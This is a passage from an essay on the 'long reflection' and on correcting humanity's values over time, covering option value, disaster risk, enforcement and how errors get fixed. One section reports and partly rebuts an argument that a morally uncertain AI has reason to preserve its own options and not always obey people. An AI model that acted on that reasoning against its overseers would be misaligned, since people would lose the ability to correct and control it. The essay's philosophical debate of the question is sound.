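Waiting also makes sense only if the opportunity is likely to still be there in a year. If there is more than a 22% chance that a rival will take over the market in the meantime, waiting is worth less than $600 and the firm should build at once.

*Option value* warns that economists use the term for several quantities. One of them compares waiting with giving up the project, and here it comes to $773. If today's widget sold for $500 instead of $200, that figure would be the same, but building now would be worth $900, so the firm shouldn't wait. An option's having value therefore doesn't show that we should keep it open.

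Launching probes that will fill distant galaxies according to a fixed goal is like building a factory that can't be resold, while starting an experimental community on one planet is more like building one that can. The analogy is limited because the firm knows both possible prices and knows that it will learn in a year which one is correct. A chooser who is deeply uncertain about values has no such numbers, and she doesn't know when, or whether, she will learn which view is right.

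### What delay costs

On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to resources, waiting slowly loses value because galaxies move out of reach. In a comment on Dai's post, Ord says we could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

Disaster during the wait is a bigger worry. Suppose a chooser expects a future worth 0.05 if she commits now and 0.10 if people first reflect for 10,000 years. If each century brings a 1% risk of a disaster that leaves nothing of value, the chance of getting through all hundred centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Waiting is then worth 0.037, less than committing now. Waiting would be better only if the risk were below about 0.7% a century. This is why Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before it reflects.

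On other views, the delay itself is objectionable. Stocker notes that 10,000 years is about 500 generations, and that many people in those generations would give up gains for the sake of remote descendants. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to condemn living people to be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a floor on which others will one day dance. If a reflection postponed radical life extension, for instance, the people who died during it would have lost centuries of life, and no later discovery could make up for that loss. Longer lives would also give more people a reason to complete the reflection, but Stocker points out that whether to extend lives is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to settle.

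Computers might shorten the wait. Stocker cites estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thought in a millionth of a second. He isn't reassured, because somebody would have to build the machine first, and he doubts that philosophy is mostly computation. Thucydides, for example, wanted to write for all time, but he could write his history only because he lived through a particular war.

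### Irreversible choices on the way to safety

Stocker argues that we can't make ourselves safe without first making the kind of choice we meant to postpone. For example, ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. *Long reflection*, a wiki entry on the idea, concludes that it may not make sense to divide the future into a safety stage followed by a reflection stage.

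Dai doubts the order for a different reason. He thinks people as flawed as we are can't secure themselves against their own mistakes, so full safety can come only once the correction is largely finished. Ord agrees that the order is a simplification but would keep it, because in his view we should deal with urgent dangers before settling down to think. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

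The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general objection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that many small choices add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require what amounts to a world government. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. The arrangement might last forever if a small group could veto any proposal to end it.

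Ord replies that he and MacAskill proposed delaying only radical steps, not banning all new technology until somebody had proved it safe. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't address smaller changes. A lenient reflection lets values drift as families, jobs and media change, without anyone deciding that they should. A strict one prevents some of that drift, but enforcing it also shapes what people value.

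How bad it would be to get stuck also depends on one's values. One commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* would prefer an endless reflection to extinction or to severe drift under economic pressure. Hanson answered that he would rather have an unconstrained society of emulated human brains.

Even modest steps to keep some options open can close others. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that a space treaty signed now could block a better one that superintelligent advisers might later draft.

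### Who takes part and who can end it

The participants in a long reflection would bring their own interests to it. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and Stocker asks whether the philosophers of a long reflection would be any more willing to condemn their own society. If that society had become safe only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, the people who benefited would have a strong motive to conclude that those AIs didn't matter.

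A commenter on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim*, a forum copy of MacAskill's essay, suggests that markets may be the best route to viatopia. Markets let people try many ways of living without a central plan. But they weight wishes by wealth and give no weight to beings who own nothing, so they favour some views about value from the start.

The rule for ending the reflection matters as much as who takes part in it. Suppose the world consists of 20 blocs that decide independently. If all must consent before anyone acts on the result, the most cautious bloc decides. Even when each is 90% likely to consent to a good result, all 20 will consent only 12% of the time. Without an enforceable rule, the most impatient bloc decides, because any bloc can end the reflection by launching its own ships. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in any century, the reflection has only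 a 13% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Stocker goes further, arguing that if everyone knew it was selfishly rational to break the reflection, they would also know it had no chance of being completed. That is too strong, since the same reasoning would rule out any lasting treaty that somebody could profit from breaking. Inspection and penalties can make cheating unprofitable. But he is right that enforcing this treaty for thousands of years would take unusually powerful institutions, and whoever ran them would have great influence over the result.

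### What counts as an improvement

A process that corrects errors needs some way to recognise them. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* illustrates this with someone trying to find the prime factors of a very large number. She finds 2 and 7 and, after a century of searching, assumes that what remains is prime. When somebody tells her another factor, she checks it by division and corrects her answer. Then a hypnotist convinces her that the factors are just 2 and 2, and she gratefully accepts this as another correction.

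With factors, she could expose the hypnotist by multiplying 2 by 2, but ethics has no equally simple check. Another commenter adds that if values are whatever a person's chosen way of reflecting produces, there is no separate right answer for the process to miss. The people running the process would still have to choose how it works. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* explains that a reflection procedure needs both an environment, which determines what options people have while they reflect, and a strategy for using those options.

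MacAskill wants better arguments to win over time. Dai objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem reach different conclusions. Each argument also has several possible replies, which have replies of their own. With three replies at every step, there are 59,049 lines of argument after ten steps, so somebody has to choose which to follow. Dai thinks we need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophy works) convincing enough for everyone to accept.

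People discover some errors only by trying things. A commenter on Dai's post describes a student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years and hates the job within a month. She can still leave, but a civilisation that turned itself into pleasure-producing matter, because more happiness seemed obviously good, would have nobody left to regret it. The commenter therefore suggests moving forward a little, seeing what happens and discussing what to do next. This is sensible, but some of the most informative steps, such as creating new kinds of minds, may also be among the hardest to reverse.

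It is also hard to tell correction from drift. The same commenter considers using the values people hold in 2026 to limit future changes, since a society that came to love what nearly everyone now hates might have fallen for some all-consuming ideology. But the commenter acknowledges that if past civilisations had done the same, they would have kept wives obedient to their husbands.

### When someone else decides first

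Those who most need to change course may be the least likely to do it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* criticises the idea that humanity should survive so that our descendants can decide whether to continue. If they are wise and kind enough to stop for moral reasons, their future is probably going fairly well already. If cruel or indifferent agents are in charge, they won't use the option to stop.

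Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that decent people can use the option to raise their future's score from 0.6 to 0.8, while indifferent agents leave theirs at −0.5. The option then raises the expected score by 0.1 but does not improve the bad future.

Dai rightly complained that the post's title claims too much, because the argument concerns only the options we keep by avoiding extinction. Limits on concentrated power, for example, could make it less likely that indifferent agents take control. But these limits have to be in place early. In an 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill says that society is handing more and more decisions to AI systems with wide discretion, and that a few people in the leading companies determine how those systems use it.

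People therefore also disagree about when to pause AI development. One participant in a discussion with Dai thought a pause would plausibly do ten times as much good if it came after AI could help with the hard problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one could make later ones easier. He also fears that AI will improve much faster at science and persuasion than at philosophy, where training data is scarce and nobody can quickly check the answers. By the time of a late pause, AIs might be very good at persuading people of bad arguments.

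### Harm from too much vigilance

Constantly looking for mistakes can also do harm. In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Dai argues that altruists who want to appear good tend to hide the risks of their projects, even from themselves. He suggests risk officers and rewards for people who take risks seriously, though he admits this could produce a show of caution with little substance. One commenter worried that "don't do risky things" turns into "don't do things". Another said that many people in AI safety and effective altruism already try to minimise the chance of failures that would make them look bad, which is the motive behind a defensive target.

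Attempts to fix human flaws could also destroy something useful. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* defends two of the habits that Dai would like to correct, arguing that the desire for status motivates people to do things and that deference to institutions helps hold society together even when those institutions produce mediocre work. Removing both habits might make society less stable without making it wiser. This is speculative, as is the hope that people would reason better without them.

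### Whether obedience and good ethical reasoning conflict

A chooser might hand the reflection to an AI that reasons well about ethics but obeys people while it does so. Dai argues that these two requirements pull apart. His argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its behaviour, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows what values ultimately are, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about it.
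2. On some plausible accounts, an AI shouldn't always serve people. If there are objective moral facts, they may conflict with what people want. If an agent's real values are those it would reach on reflection, the AI's may differ from ours.
3. A competent AI therefore can't be certain that it ought to do what people want.
4. Like an uncertain human, it would have reason to preserve its own options until it knew more.

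Training an AI to be certain that obedience is right could damage its reasoning. It might adopt the view that there are no moral facts because that view fits obedience best. It might admit uncertainty in general but never apply it to its own values, or it might learn to hide its doubts.

The third step is convincing, but the fourth doesn't show that the AI should disobey. A civil servant can doubt that the government is right and still carry out its lawful orders. An uncertain AI also has a reason to defer, since its own reasoning may be faulty in ways it can't detect.

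That reason weakens as the AI becomes more reliable. If the AI is right in 80% of its yes-or-no disagreements with people, strict obedience gives the wrong answer in 80% of them. People still have grounds to require obedience, because they may be unable to tell this AI from one that is equally confident and usually wrong. So an agent built to obey can act differently from one built to reason well, most clearly when the AI is the better reasoner and people can't verify that it is.

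One commenter suggested having some systems research philosophy without acting on it, others plan on behalf of people, and others just follow instructions. No single agent would then need to be both obedient and wise. But people would still have to decide which philosophical results to accept, and they would still have the flaws that Dai lists.

### Starting wrong and improving

The best reply to these objections is that a process able to notice its own mistakes doesn't have to start with the right values. Suppose that in any century, a society that is wrong about some moral issue has a chance c of correcting itself, and a society that is right has a chance e of falling into error. In the long run, the chance that it is right is

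c / (c + e)

wherever it began.

| Chance of correction and of new error per century | Starting view | Right after 1,000 years | Right after 5,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% and 2% | Wrong | 60% | 83% |
| 10% and 2% | Right | 88% | 83% |
| 2% and 10% | Wrong | 12% | 17% |
| 2% and 10% | Right | 40% | 17% |

After 5,000 years, the starting view hardly matters compared with whether the society corrects errors more often than it makes them. In the last row, a society that starts with the right view is likely to lose it over a long reflection. Even the better process doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If five independent issues all have to be right, an 83% chance on each gives only a 40% chance overall. The model also leaves out lock-in, which could make permanent whatever view people held at the time.

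So a society that leaves its target open has to get less right at the start than one that fixes a final target, but it still has to get some things right. Critics must be free to speak, others must be able to recognise sound criticism, and those in power must be willing to act on it. People with different values also disagree about what counts as a correction. If a society gives up a religion, some will think it has corrected an error and others will think it has made one.

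History offers some evidence about the rates. Ord is optimistic because he sees great moral progress over the last three thousand years, often when very few people were free to think about ethics. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks technology explains much of this progress, since rich people today can pay for services and machines and don't need slaves. The commenter also points out that most people condemn the mistreatment of farmed animals but continue to pay for it. To compare the two explanations, we could look for reforms that people adopted while they were still costly. If people nearly always waited until reforms were inexpensive, we should expect less from further reflection.

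Researchers could also give groups with different starting views the same evidence, in different orders, and see whether their views converge. They would need to check for shared mistakes, because people can agree on reflection and still be wrong. To test AI advisers, researchers could plant flaws in moral arguments and measure whether people with AI advice find more or fewer of them than people without it. This would only measure how well people find errors that the researchers already know about, and people could be much worse at finding errors that nobody has yet recognised. Dai suggests that AIs might give very different philosophical answers to different people, which researchers could test by varying who asks.
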